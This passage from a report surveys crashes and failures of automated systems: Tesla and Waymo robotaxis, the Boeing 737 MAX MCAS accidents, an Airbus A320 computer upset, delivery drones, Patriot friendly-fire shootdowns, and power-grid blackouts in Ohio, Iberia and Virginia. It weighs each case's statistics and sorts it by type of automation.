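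Loynds (2026) reported in November, in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, that Tesla's purpose-built Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months of service. According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* (roughly, "The first two months did not go well for Tesla's robotaxis"), four occurred in driverless service at about 5 mph or less, and the two with reported injuries occurred at higher speeds in trials with test drivers aboard.

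### Waymo, school buses and a child

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing red lights with its stop arm out. Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly failed to do so in Austin and Atlanta. The company finished installing a software fix on 17 November 2025 and filed a formal recall in December.

On 12 January 2026 a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus, ahead of any other vehicle. It then sent a query to remote assistance, the off-site staff who help when a car's software can't determine what to do, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Nobody was hurt. The wider series of violations probably belongs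 in the "learned model" category, but in this incident the wrong answer came from a person.

Later that month, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* put Austin's count at two dozen or more violations, at least four of them since the fix. Waymo replied that none had involved a collision and that human drivers in Austin were committing more than 10,000 such violations a year.

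On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the reported incidents came after the fix, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) and The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

The incidents after the fix show that it was incomplete, but most incidents could fall in that period even if the rate per mile had dropped. The period covers nearly a year of driving, and Waymo's mileage was growing quickly. Its cars drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, compared with 171 million in the company's whole history up to then.

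In Waymo's most prominent collision of the period, one of its cars struck a nine-year-old girl near her school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. Early accounts described her running from behind a double-parked SUV. According to the NTSB's more specific preliminary findings, she got out of the last of five cars queuing at a junction and hurried across the road in front of that car. Waymo says its car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact. The girl had minor injuries.

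Waymo claims that a human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph, according to bzh.life's *Роботаксі Waymo збило дитину в США* ("Waymo robotaxi hits a child in the US"). An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. But this is Waymo's own estimate, and it covers only the braking. NHTSA is also asking whether 17 mph was too fast with children nearby, as BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child* explains. A careful driver might have been going more slowly before the girl appeared. The case is provisionally labelled "learned model" because no investigator has yet found a fault.

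### Is Waymo safer than human drivers?

The newest peer-reviewed comparison is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million driverless miles. It found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes than the human benchmark, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*.

Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, independently compared about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles in the same cities, excluding freeways. No journal has published the study yet. A ratio below 1 means that Waymo crashed less often per mile. If the 95% confidence interval includes 1, chance could explain the difference.

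| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Non-fatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Rear-ending another car | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Being rear-ended | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Involving a cyclist | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

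The injury result is strong. The cyclist result rests on three Waymo crashes and says almost nothing.

Waymo's own figures cover 271.3 million miles through June 2026. They show 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the benchmark of 3.77. They also show three crashes with serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the about 58 expected at the benchmark rate.

The benchmarks differ a great deal. For San Francisco, Waymo's is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and the insurers' is 1.27. Waymo adds an allowance for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police and gives more weight to the busy streets its cars use. The insurers' figure covers the whole urban area, including quieter suburbs. Both choices are defensible. Across all cities, both methods give a reduction of just over 80%, but the gap in San Francisco is a reason to be cautious about figures for a single city.

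Empty cars also make injury rates harder to compare. About half of the driverless Waymos in the insurers' sample had nobody aboard, so fewer people could get hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports an injury in 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of crashes with human drivers. Counting only occupied driverless cars raises the driverless figure to 44%, closing about 42% of the gap. Having fewer people in crashes is still a benefit, unless the empty trips add enough traffic to cancel it.

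Another objection is that the average driver is a poor standard, because the human figures include people who are drunk, speeding or looking at a phone. Streetsblog USA (2026) called the standard far too low, and Teoh and colleagues concede that beating it doesn't make a fleet "safe". The drivers robotaxis would replace, including the drunk ones, are the relevant comparison for deciding whether robotaxis would reduce injuries on today's roads, but a regulator asking whether Waymo could have avoided a given crash needs a stricter standard.

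Waymo's cars also seem to err mostly by being too cautious. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes with an injury or airbag deployment between August 2025 and March 2026, and in 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. But caution can still hurt people. In October 2025, a Waymo that wasn't cleared for freeways took a wrong turn onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in a live lane. An SUV swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people reported back pain.

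### How many miles without a death?

Fatal crashes are too rare for these methods to show a difference. The human drivers in the insurers' data were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have had about 1.1 fatal crashes in its 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but a fleet with the same rate as human drivers would also have had none about a third of the time.

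Statisticians use the "rule of three" to work out what a clean record can prove. Suppose deaths occur independently at a rate of r per mile. The chance of no deaths in n miles is e^(−rn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n

About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. A fleet with no deaths would have to drive 250 million miles (3 ÷ (1.2 / 100 million)) to show that its death rate is no higher. Waymo's fleet has driven that far, but people have died in crashes involving its cars. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco killed a man by hitting stopped cars, one of them an empty Waymo. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car*, 2026).

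Neither death appears to be Waymo's fault, but statistics for human drivers include deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison must include these two. Counting one death raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n and the distance needed to roughly 395 million miles, and counting both raises the distance to 525 million. Using the rate of involvement in fatal crashes instead of the death rate would shorten those distances, because a crash between two cars would count once for each car.

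More miles won't remove every doubt. Waymo keeps changing its software, so its total mileage combines old and new versions. The national death rate also includes rural roads and freeways, where Waymo's cars have done little driving.

### Few victims at a time

Each of these crashes hurt very few people. The 211 frontal Autopilot crashes caused 63 deaths and injuries, fewer than one for every three crashes. A car carries only a few people and stops soon after it hits something, and one crash seldom makes the next more likely.

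Total deaths grow with the distance driven. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, and at 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, that comes to roughly 40,000 deaths. If automated cars drove all those miles and cut the death rate by 80%, a reduction nobody has yet shown, they would still be involved in about 8,000 deaths a year. Almost none of those crashes would come near the 50-casualty threshold in California's SB 53.

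Shared software can stop a whole fleet at once, as in Wuhan. The school bus fault may also be present in all 2,895 vehicles, but it can injure a child only when one of those vehicles meets a school bus while a child is crossing.

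## Aircraft and drones that act on false readings

An airliner carries far more people than a car and can't pull over when its software fails. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in less than five months. Each crash killed more than three times as many people as the 50-casualty threshold in California's SB 53.

### How MCAS worked

The false readings in both crashes came from a sensor that measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If the angle gets too steep, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing found during early design that they tended to lift the nose further when the angle was already high. Boeing's fixes included software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

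The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the rules that MCAS followed:

1. Act only when a pilot is flying by hand, the flaps are retracted and the angle of attack is above a threshold.
2. Tilt the stabiliser to push the nose down.
3. Move the stabiliser back once the angle falls below the threshold.
4. If the pilots have used the trim switches on their control wheels and the angle is still too high, push the nose down again after five seconds.

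When the sensor reads correctly, the sequence ends once the nose comes down and the angle falls, but if the sensor is stuck on a high value, the measured angle never falls and the sequence can repeat until the pilots cut the power to the stabiliser or the aircraft hits the ground. The MAX had a sensor on each side of the fuselage, but the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* explains that MCAS used only one of them, so a disagreement between the two did not stop it. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the flight manual and the pilots' training.

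The label for both crashes is fixed-rule automation.

### Three flights with the same fault

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a refurbished left-hand sensor to a Lion Air MAX. It read about 20 degrees too high. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the stall warning shook the captain's control column from take-off to landing, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. A third pilot, riding in the cockpit as a passenger, recognised what was happening. The captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the motor that moves the stabiliser. When he reconnected it, the problem came back almost at once, so he disconnected it again and the crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight.

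After landing, the captain told an engineer about warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed, but the aircraft's log did not mention the shaking column or the use of the cutout procedure. In the extract published by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the Indonesian investigators listed this omission as a contributing factor because it left the mechanics in Jakarta and the next crew without the information they most needed.

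The next crew took off the following morning as Lion Air flight 610. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The pilots trimmed it back up, and about five seconds after they finished, MCAS pushed again. Extending the flaps stopped it for almost two minutes. After the crew retracted them, it activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered every push, though the last few only partly. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people aboard, and a diver later died while recovering bodies.

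On 10 March 2019 the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, 59 degrees above the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain only partly corrected it. After a second push, the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. That stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser tilted, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The flight recorder shows two brief electric trim commands about 32 seconds before impact. These would have been possible only with the motor reconnected. Five seconds later MCAS pushed again, and the aircraft dived. All 157 people on board died.

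Investigators still disagree about how much the Ethiopian crew contributed. Ethiopia's final report, summarised in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, named the repeated MCAS commands as the most probable cause. The NTSB and the French accident investigation bureau, BEA (2023), accepted MCAS's role but thought the report paid too little attention to the crew's performance. BEA was especially interested in the period before MCAS first activated. The NTSB also rejected a finding that electrical faults on the aircraft had produced the false reading. The possibility that a more practised crew might have saved the aircraft does little to excuse a design that needed such a crew, within minutes of take-off, to survive the failure of one sensor.

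### The pilot in the safety assessment

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't, and rated the hazard "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating determines the requirements that the equipment must meet. US rules don't allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, so a higher rating would have made it very hard to justify relying on one sensor.

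The "major" rating depended on how pilots would respond. Following guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Boeing assumed that a crew would readily recognise the unwanted movement, act immediately to relieve the force on the controls, need no exceptional skill or strength, and carry out the emergency procedure for a runaway stabiliser from memory. Boeing then tested pilots in a simulator. It repeated the evaluation with pilots when it extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016, and kept the same rating.

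In Boeing's simulator tests, engineers made the stabiliser move as MCAS would have moved it, but they did not simulate the faulty angle-of-attack sensor that set off the system. On a real MAX, a bad sensor would also shake the captain's column and trigger warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The test pilots had only the stabiliser movement to deal with, while the two Lion Air crews and the Ethiopian crew had several problems that began before MCAS activated. None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed, and the NTSB concluded that Boeing's assessment had not adequately considered the effect of so many alerts.

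Uber's one-second braking delay in Tempe rested on a similar assumption about the human backup. In both designs, that backup was largely theoretical because nobody had tested it under the conditions in which it would be needed.

### What aviation's safety system missed

Aviation usually learns from its accidents better than other industries do. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, an international agreement, provides for investigations that aim to prevent accidents rather than assign blame, and gives the countries that designed and built the aircraft a part in them. The investigating body is normally separate from the regulator. The NTSB, which investigates accidents in the United States, told the Senate that it can recommend changes but cannot regulate or certify anything. This separation leaves it free to criticise the FAA, as it did over the MAX.

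The FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a legal order that forbids anyone to fly an affected aircraft without making the required change. Pilots and mechanics can also report near misses confidentially to NASA, which removes their names and shares information about the hazards. According to an FAA figure in the House Subcommittee on Aviation's *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019), the risk of a fatal commercial accident in the United States had fallen by 95% since 1997. The figure doesn't show how much these practices contributed to the fall.

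The FAA issued a directive on 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash. It changed the manual to describe the possible signs of a false angle-of-attack reading and to instruct pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them in that position. Aerospace America (2019) reported that the directive did not mention MCAS. Because the directive did not change the aircraft, the FAA was still relying on pilots to respond quickly, a safeguard that had just failed.

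On 3 December the FAA completed a risk analysis. It estimated that, without a correction, a fleet of 4,800 Boeing 737 MAX aircraft would have 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years, according to Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019). AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the FAA also concluded that 99 out of 100 crews could follow the directive and react successfully within 10 seconds. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

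A rough calculation shows that the first estimate could look reassuring over a few months. If 4,800 aircraft fly for 45 years, they accumulate 216,000 aircraft-years, so 15.4 accidents is about one for every 14,000 aircraft-years. The two crashes were 132 days apart, and fewer than 400 MAX aircraft were in service between them. Those aircraft accumulated less than 145 aircraft-years, so by that estimate the chance of another crash in that time was about 1%. The chance would be perhaps twice that if most aircraft retire well before 45 years, and lower if the directive helped.

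By December 2018, before the second crash, the FAA already had reason to doubt its figure of 99 in 100 for pilots. Two crews had met the fault by then. One lost the aircraft, and the other had help from a third pilot. Two flights are too few to calculate a success rate, but their outcomes fit poorly with a rate of 99 in 100. The second crash doesn't prove that the estimate was wrong, since events with a 1% chance do happen.

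Other parts of the system also fell short. The Denpasar crew's near miss could have been an especially useful warning, but the log omitted the essential details. That November, a US airline captain complained through NASA's confidential reporting system that the MAX manual was badly inadequate, but the complaint did not lead to a grounding. Indonesia published its final report a year after the crash, which is normal for such an investigation but was too late to prevent the second crash. The NTSB issued its recommendations on assumptions about pilots in September 2019, and the public learned of the FAA's risk analysis only that December, at a congressional hearing.

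The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the Ethiopian crash. The House committee's report, written by its Democratic staff, blames Boeing's design and management and weak FAA oversight. It also notes that Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had complied with the rules. If they were right, the rules allowed the single sensor and the untested assumption about pilots.

### The A320: one bad computer, 6,000 aircraft

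The same system worked much better in a more recent case. On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising in smooth air at 35,000 feet on its way from Cancún to Newark when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the dive after four or five seconds, according to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 22 of the 124 people on board had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

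JetBlue's engineers traced the movement to one of the elevator and aileron computers, which move the control surfaces in response to commands. Airbus then identified a weakness in computers running a recent software version called L104. High-energy particles from space can change a single bit in a computer's memory from 0 to 1 or back, and in L104 such a change could apparently produce a false command. Airbus (2025) blamed intense solar radiation. Belgium's solar monitoring centre disagrees because no burst of solar particles was under way that day. It thinks a cosmic ray from outside the solar system is more likely (SIDC, *Single Event Upset*).

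Engineers have known about flipped bits for decades. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, describes two common protections. Several computers can make the same calculation and reject a result that differs from the majority, or a program can keep three copies of each critical value and repair a damaged one from the others. Daniels, a safety engineer, suspects that L104 added a function that the other computers did not check and that lacked the second protection, but Airbus has not published the details.

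On 28 November, 29 days after the incident, Airbus told airlines to act, and the European and US regulators issued emergency directives the same day. Airlines had to replace or modify every affected computer before the aircraft's next passenger flight. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and by 1 December Airbus had fewer than 100 left to modify. In the United States, the directive covered 2,007 aircraft, of which about 550 might need the change. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates three hours of labour per aircraft, at a cost of $255.

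Regulators stopped the fleet before they were certain of the cause because, in the worst case, an elevator movement could be violent enough to overload the aircraft's structure. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive* (2026), which replaced the European regulator's emergency version in July 2026, still calls the computer only a "possible contributing factor". The case is provisionally labelled fixed-rule automation.

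Regulators had an easier remedy for the A320 than for the MAX. Airlines could return the A320 to its previous software, L103+, in a few hours. The MAX had no earlier version without the flaw, so the equivalent step in November 2018 would have been to ground it until Boeing had written and certified a correction. Even so, regulators ordered the faulty component removed from the A320 after 22 minor injuries, while their first order on the MAX left its faulty component in place after 189 deaths.

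Adding sensors would not have fully solved the problem on either aircraft. In October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 with three units supplying angle-of-attack data dived over the Indian Ocean because one unit produced false spikes. Two spikes about 1.2 seconds apart got past the software's checks and triggered a nose-down command. The dive injured more than 100 passengers. Airbus had to redesign both the faulty unit and the way the software handled disagreement between units.

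Shared systems on the ground can also stop flights. *FBI probes software update behind US ground stop* (Stan, 2026) describes an outage at all 22 US air traffic control centres that grounded departures for hours in November 2026.

### Civil drones

Small drones have fewer backups than airliners, and often no pilot who could notice a false reading in time. In December 2024, two of Amazon's delivery drones, which weigh roughly 80 pounds, fell from about 200 feet within minutes of each other at a test site in Oregon. Bloomberg reported in 2025, citing NTSB documents, that their laser sensors had misread light rain as the ground, so the software registered a landing and switched off the propellers. Unlike an earlier model, these drones had no switches on their undersides to confirm contact with the ground. Amazon disputed that such switches would have prevented the crashes.

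This is the clearest civil drone case in which the automation itself failed, and it closely resembles MCAS. The rule to stop the propellers after landing was sensible, but a single type of sensor could trigger it at any height. The system probably counts as fixed-rule automation. Nobody was hurt, because Amazon was testing over its own site.

The causes of drone collisions with structures are less clear. On 1 October 2025, two Amazon drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, one shortly after the other, and the NTSB opened an investigation. In November, another Amazon drone clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas. Cranes and thin cables are hard to avoid because stored maps may not include them and sensors may detect them late. The two crane collisions suggest that the drones shared a weakness, but they don't show whether it was in a learned model, a fixed rule or the route planning.

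The worst injury in these cases occurred in December 2024, when a drone fell out of formation at a holiday light show in Orlando, Florida, and hit a seven-year-old boy, who needed heart surgery. Hundreds of drones were flying paths that the operator had loaded in advance. The NTSB's account points to setup mistakes that brought those paths too close to the crowd. This case is also labeled fixed-rule automation, although the bad input came from people rather than a sensor.

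### Military systems

The best-documented military failures are more than twenty years old. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. A Patriot battery tracks objects by radar, and its computer classifies them by features such as speed and flight path, using rules that engineers wrote. It can fire automatically or on its crew's command.

On 23 March a battery's computer classified a British Tornado jet as a missile heading straight for it. The Tornado did not answer the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and fired, killing both airmen. The British board of inquiry criticised the classification rules for being too broad and the crew's training for not teaching them to recognise false alarms. On 2 April another battery shot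 down a US Navy F/A-18 after a similar misclassification, killing its pilot.

Both cases count as failures of fixed-rule automation, even though people took part in the decisions. A US Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that the Patriot system was largely automatic and that its crews had been trained to trust the software. Like the simulator pilots at Boeing, the Patriot crews had practised for a simpler situation than the one they faced.

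The Patriot's record looks much worse when friendly-fire shootings are compared with the number of targets it fired on than with the number of friendly aircraft its radars could have observed. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and the task force estimated that Patriot radars could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so two shootings is a tiny rate. But US batteries fired on only eleven targets in the war, nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18% of the targets were friendly. The rate per observation matters to a pilot deciding whether to fly, but the share of targets is more useful to an officer deciding whether to let the system fire.

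The Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, is a famous example of autonomous killing, but the evidence is weak. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts on Libya reported that drones and autonomous weapons "such as" the Kargu-2 had hunted down retreating forces during fighting near Tripoli the previous year. It said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel established that Kargu-2s had reached Libya in breach of an arms embargo, but it did not identify anyone whom a Kargu-2 had killed, or show that one had selected its own target in any particular attack. The manufacturer has said that an operator must approve each strike.

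Even if a Kargu-2 did choose and kill a soldier, it would not belong with the Patriot cases, because a weapon that hits the kind of target its user wanted has worked, however objectionable its use. Most drone deaths in war, including those in Ukraine, come from working weapons that people aim. In the US drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, people misread the video and ordered the attack, and the missile hit where they aimed it. Counting such deaths as failures of autonomy would greatly overstate the harm those failures have caused.

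The number of failures could also be much higher than the number on public record. Armies have no public register of malfunctions like the one for car crashes, and they usually keep their weapons' logs secret. Wreckage seldom shows whether an operator or the software chose the target, and radio jamming can make a remotely piloted drone crash in much the same way as an autonomous one. The Patriot shootings are well documented largely because the victims were allied airmen, whose governments could demand an explanation. Civilians have no comparable investigator when a drone mistakes their car for a military vehicle.

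## Power grids where protective automation disconnects everything together

A power grid joins thousands of generators to millions of customers, so a disturbance in one place can reach the rest in seconds. In April 2025, the grid of mainland Spain and Portugal, which serves more than 50 million people, collapsed within half a minute of the first large loss of generation. Most of the equipment that disconnected did so automatically, following settings its owners had chosen.

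Too much current overheats a power line, too high a voltage breaks down insulation, and a turbine running at the wrong speed can be destroyed by vibration. Because this equipment is expensive and slow to replace, engineers fit relays that disconnect it at set limits. Each relay protects one line or machine, and engineers set its limits with little regard for whether the grid will need that equipment when the relay trips. If many relays have similar limits, a single disturbance can trip them all.

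### Balance and frequency

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so supply has to match demand at every moment. Any mismatch first changes the speed of the generators, which all spin in step. Their speed sets the grid's frequency, normally 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. The generators speed up if a large customer disconnects, and if a power station fails, the remaining ones slow down as they give up some of their energy of motion.

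The initial rate of change, in Hz per second, is:

f0·ΔP / (2·H·S)

- f0 is the normal frequency.
- ΔP is the sudden imbalance, in gigawatts (GW).
- S is the combined rating of the connected generators, in gigavolt-amperes (GVA), a unit close to the gigawatt.
- H is the inertia constant, the number of seconds for which the spinning machines could supply their full rating from their energy of motion alone.

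The 2 is there because energy of motion depends on the square of speed, so slowing by 1% releases about 2% of the energy.

If H is 3 seconds and 3 GW of generation fails, the frequency of a 50 Hz, 30 GVA system starts to fall at 50 × 3 / (2 × 3 × 30), or about 0.83 Hz per second. On a 60 Hz, 500 GVA system, it starts to fall at only 0.06 Hz per second. The small system could be in serious trouble within two seconds, while other power stations on the large one have time to raise their output.

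If the frequency falls too far, relays cut off blocks of customers to keep the rest of the grid running. If it keeps falling, generators disconnect to prevent damage to their equipment, which deepens the power shortage.

### Voltage

Frequency is nearly the same across a whole grid, but voltage varies from place to place. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth between equipment and its electric and magnetic fields without doing net work. Local voltage rises when equipment supplies reactive power and falls when equipment absorbs it. A heavily loaded line absorbs reactive power, while a lightly loaded one produces it.

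Operators balance reactive power with capacitors, which supply it, and reactors, which absorb it. Generators can do either. When a large load or a generator that is absorbing reactive power disconnects, the voltage nearby can jump even if the grid as a whole has plenty of power. High voltage was the main problem in both Spain in 2025 and Virginia in 2026, but the larger North American blackout of 2003 began with overloaded lines that control room operators didn't know about.

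### Ohio, 2003: the alarms that stopped

At 2:14 p.m. on 14 August 2003, the alarm software stalled in the control room of FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio. It gave no sign that it had stopped, so the lack of alarms looked normal to the operators. The official 2004 report of the US–Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that the company's computer staff learned of server crashes and restarted the machines, but didn't check with the operators that the alarms were working. Engineers later traced the fault to a race condition, in which two processes tried to use the same data at once.

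Between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m., three high-voltage lines touched trees that FirstEnergy had let grow too tall. None was carrying more than its rated load. As each line disconnected, its power shifted to other lines. Neighbouring utilities telephoned about signs of trouble, but the operators had received no matching alarms and did not take the calls seriously enough. The regional coordinator was little help because its own analysis software was not working for most of the afternoon. For part of that time, this was because an engineer had repaired the software and forgotten to turn its automatic runs back on.

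According to the task force, cutting off customers using about 1,500 megawatts (MW) around Cleveland and Akron might still have contained the problem, but nobody did this. Just before 4:06 p.m., a relay disconnected another major line, Sammis–Star, although the line had no short circuit. The relay had measured high current and low voltage, which usually indicate a short circuit but can also come from an overload.

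The power that had flowed through Ohio then surged along other routes, and more relays disconnected lines from Michigan to New York. Within about seven minutes, more than 500 generating units had shut down and some 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power.

Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated in 2012 that about 90 more people than expected died in New York City during the blackout, most of them from disease rather than accidents. Such deaths are hard to identify individually because a death from heart failure in a hot apartment looks much like any other death from heart failure. Only a comparison with normal death rates shows the excess.

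The labels for this case are ordinary software, for the alarms, and fixed-rule automation, for the relays. It involved no learned model.

### Spain and Portugal, 2025: a cascade of high voltage

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) calls the blackout of 28 April 2025 Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first of its kind caused by overvoltage. ENTSO-E is the association of European grid operators, and its 49-member panel included both operators and regulators.

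Voltages in Spain had varied noticeably since 10:30 that morning. Around midday, power began to swing back and forth between parts of the European grid. The Spanish and French operators damped these oscillations using an agreed procedure, but this left some lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. It was still within the permitted range.

Spain allowed voltages of up to 435 kilovolts on its main network, compared with 420 in Portugal, and generators could disconnect at voltages only slightly higher. Spain's shunt reactors could have absorbed more reactive power, but operators had disconnected some of them when the voltage was low during the oscillations. Operators had to reconnect them manually, which took time. At 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use.

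The generators did less to control the voltage than they could have. Many wind and solar plants kept their reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output and did not adjust it when the voltage changed. When their output changed quickly, the voltage did too. Conventional power stations were required to adjust their reactive power, but some did not do so fully and faced no financial penalty.

The collapse took 24 seconds.

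| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of wind and solar generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar generation disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW of wind and solar generation disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal drop out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

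The plants that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power. Without them the voltage rose further and pushed more plants past their limits, so the event was a cascade as well as a common-mode failure. Small rooftop solar units also tripped, according to data from one inverter maker.

Some plants did not have to disconnect when they did. The panel found that many protection settings differed from the official requirements or did not suit the needs of the grid. The last line of defence, automatically cutting off customers, was designed for a shortage of power. It activated but could not stop the collapse, because cutting off customers also reduces the load on power lines and tends to raise the voltage.

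The blackout started an argument about Spain's reliance on renewable energy and its plan to close its nuclear plants. The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that the Spanish government and some experts rejected the idea that renewables had left the grid vulnerable. The panel's findings partly support both sides. Wind and solar plants were the first to disconnect in large numbers, and their fixed settings made the voltage harder to control. But a solar plant's electronics can control voltage if the rules require it and the owner sets them up to do so, and the conventional plants also underperformed.

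Digital Substation notes that the grid had too few synchronised measuring devices for investigators to fully reconstruct the oscillations in the minutes beforehand.

The panel's job was to explain the technical failure. News reports linked at least eight deaths to the blackout, including three members of a Galician family poisoned by generator fumes. Eight is a minimum because news reports miss some deaths. Nobody could have counted New York's 90 deaths in the 2003 blackout from news reports either. Given these deaths and a disruption that halted two countries, the blackout would probably count as an AI disaster if an AI system had caused it. The panel did not list an AI system among the root causes, so this report classifies the blackout as a failure of fixed-rule automation.

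### Virginia: the load that left

Northern Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centres. They get their power through PJM, which operates the grid for 67 million people between Washington and Chicago. Twice, on July days two years apart, a fault on a single line there caused dozens of data centres to disconnect from the grid at once.

The first was on 10 July 2024, when a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line. This account comes from the *Incident Review* by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid reliability standards. Most faults on overhead lines clear by themselves, for instance when a branch falls away, so automatic equipment briefly disconnects the line and then reconnects it. This fault was permanent, so each reconnection caused another fault. Voltage dipped six times within 82 seconds, for 42 to 66 milliseconds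 each time.

Data centres have batteries or flywheels to keep their computers running through such dips. A battery system usually returns the load to the grid soon after the voltage recovers. A rotary system, which pairs a flywheel with a diesel engine, starts the engine and typically needs someone to switch the load back by hand. Some sites also switched entirely to backup power after a set number of dips, typically three within a minute, and stayed on it until staff reconnected them to the grid.

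At the third dip, about 1,260 MW disconnected at once and stayed off for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, all of it data centre load, and the utility's equipment disconnected none of it. The line's retries and the data centres' counting rule were each reasonable, but different companies had designed them, and together they caused one broken part to disconnect as much demand as a large city uses.

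On 22 July 2026 a conductor pulled out of its sleeve on another 230-kilovolt line. Improperly tightened bolts had apparently let the sleeve overheat. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents the preliminary findings of PJM and Dominion, the local utility. The line's protection worked as designed, clearing the initial fault at 7:56:09 a.m. and each later one within two or three cycles (33 to 50 milliseconds). Automatic equipment tried to re-energise the line immediately, then again at 7:56:25 and 7:56:30. Three seconds after the last attempt, 2,970 MW of data-centre load disconnected from the grid.

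Their disconnection raised the voltage, which caused a second group, totalling 1,099 MW, to disconnect as well. This second step makes the 2026 event more worrying than the 2024 one, because this time the data centres started a small cascade, by the same mechanism as the Spanish generators. The cascade stopped there because some capacitors disconnected automatically, operators connected reactors, and PJM reduced generation.

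| | 10 July 2024 | 22 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Load that left | About 1,500 MW | About 3,800 MW |
| Pattern | Mostly at the third dip | Two waves |
| Highest frequency | 60.047 Hz | 60.092 Hz |
| Return to the grid | Hours, for most of it | Within 30 minutes |

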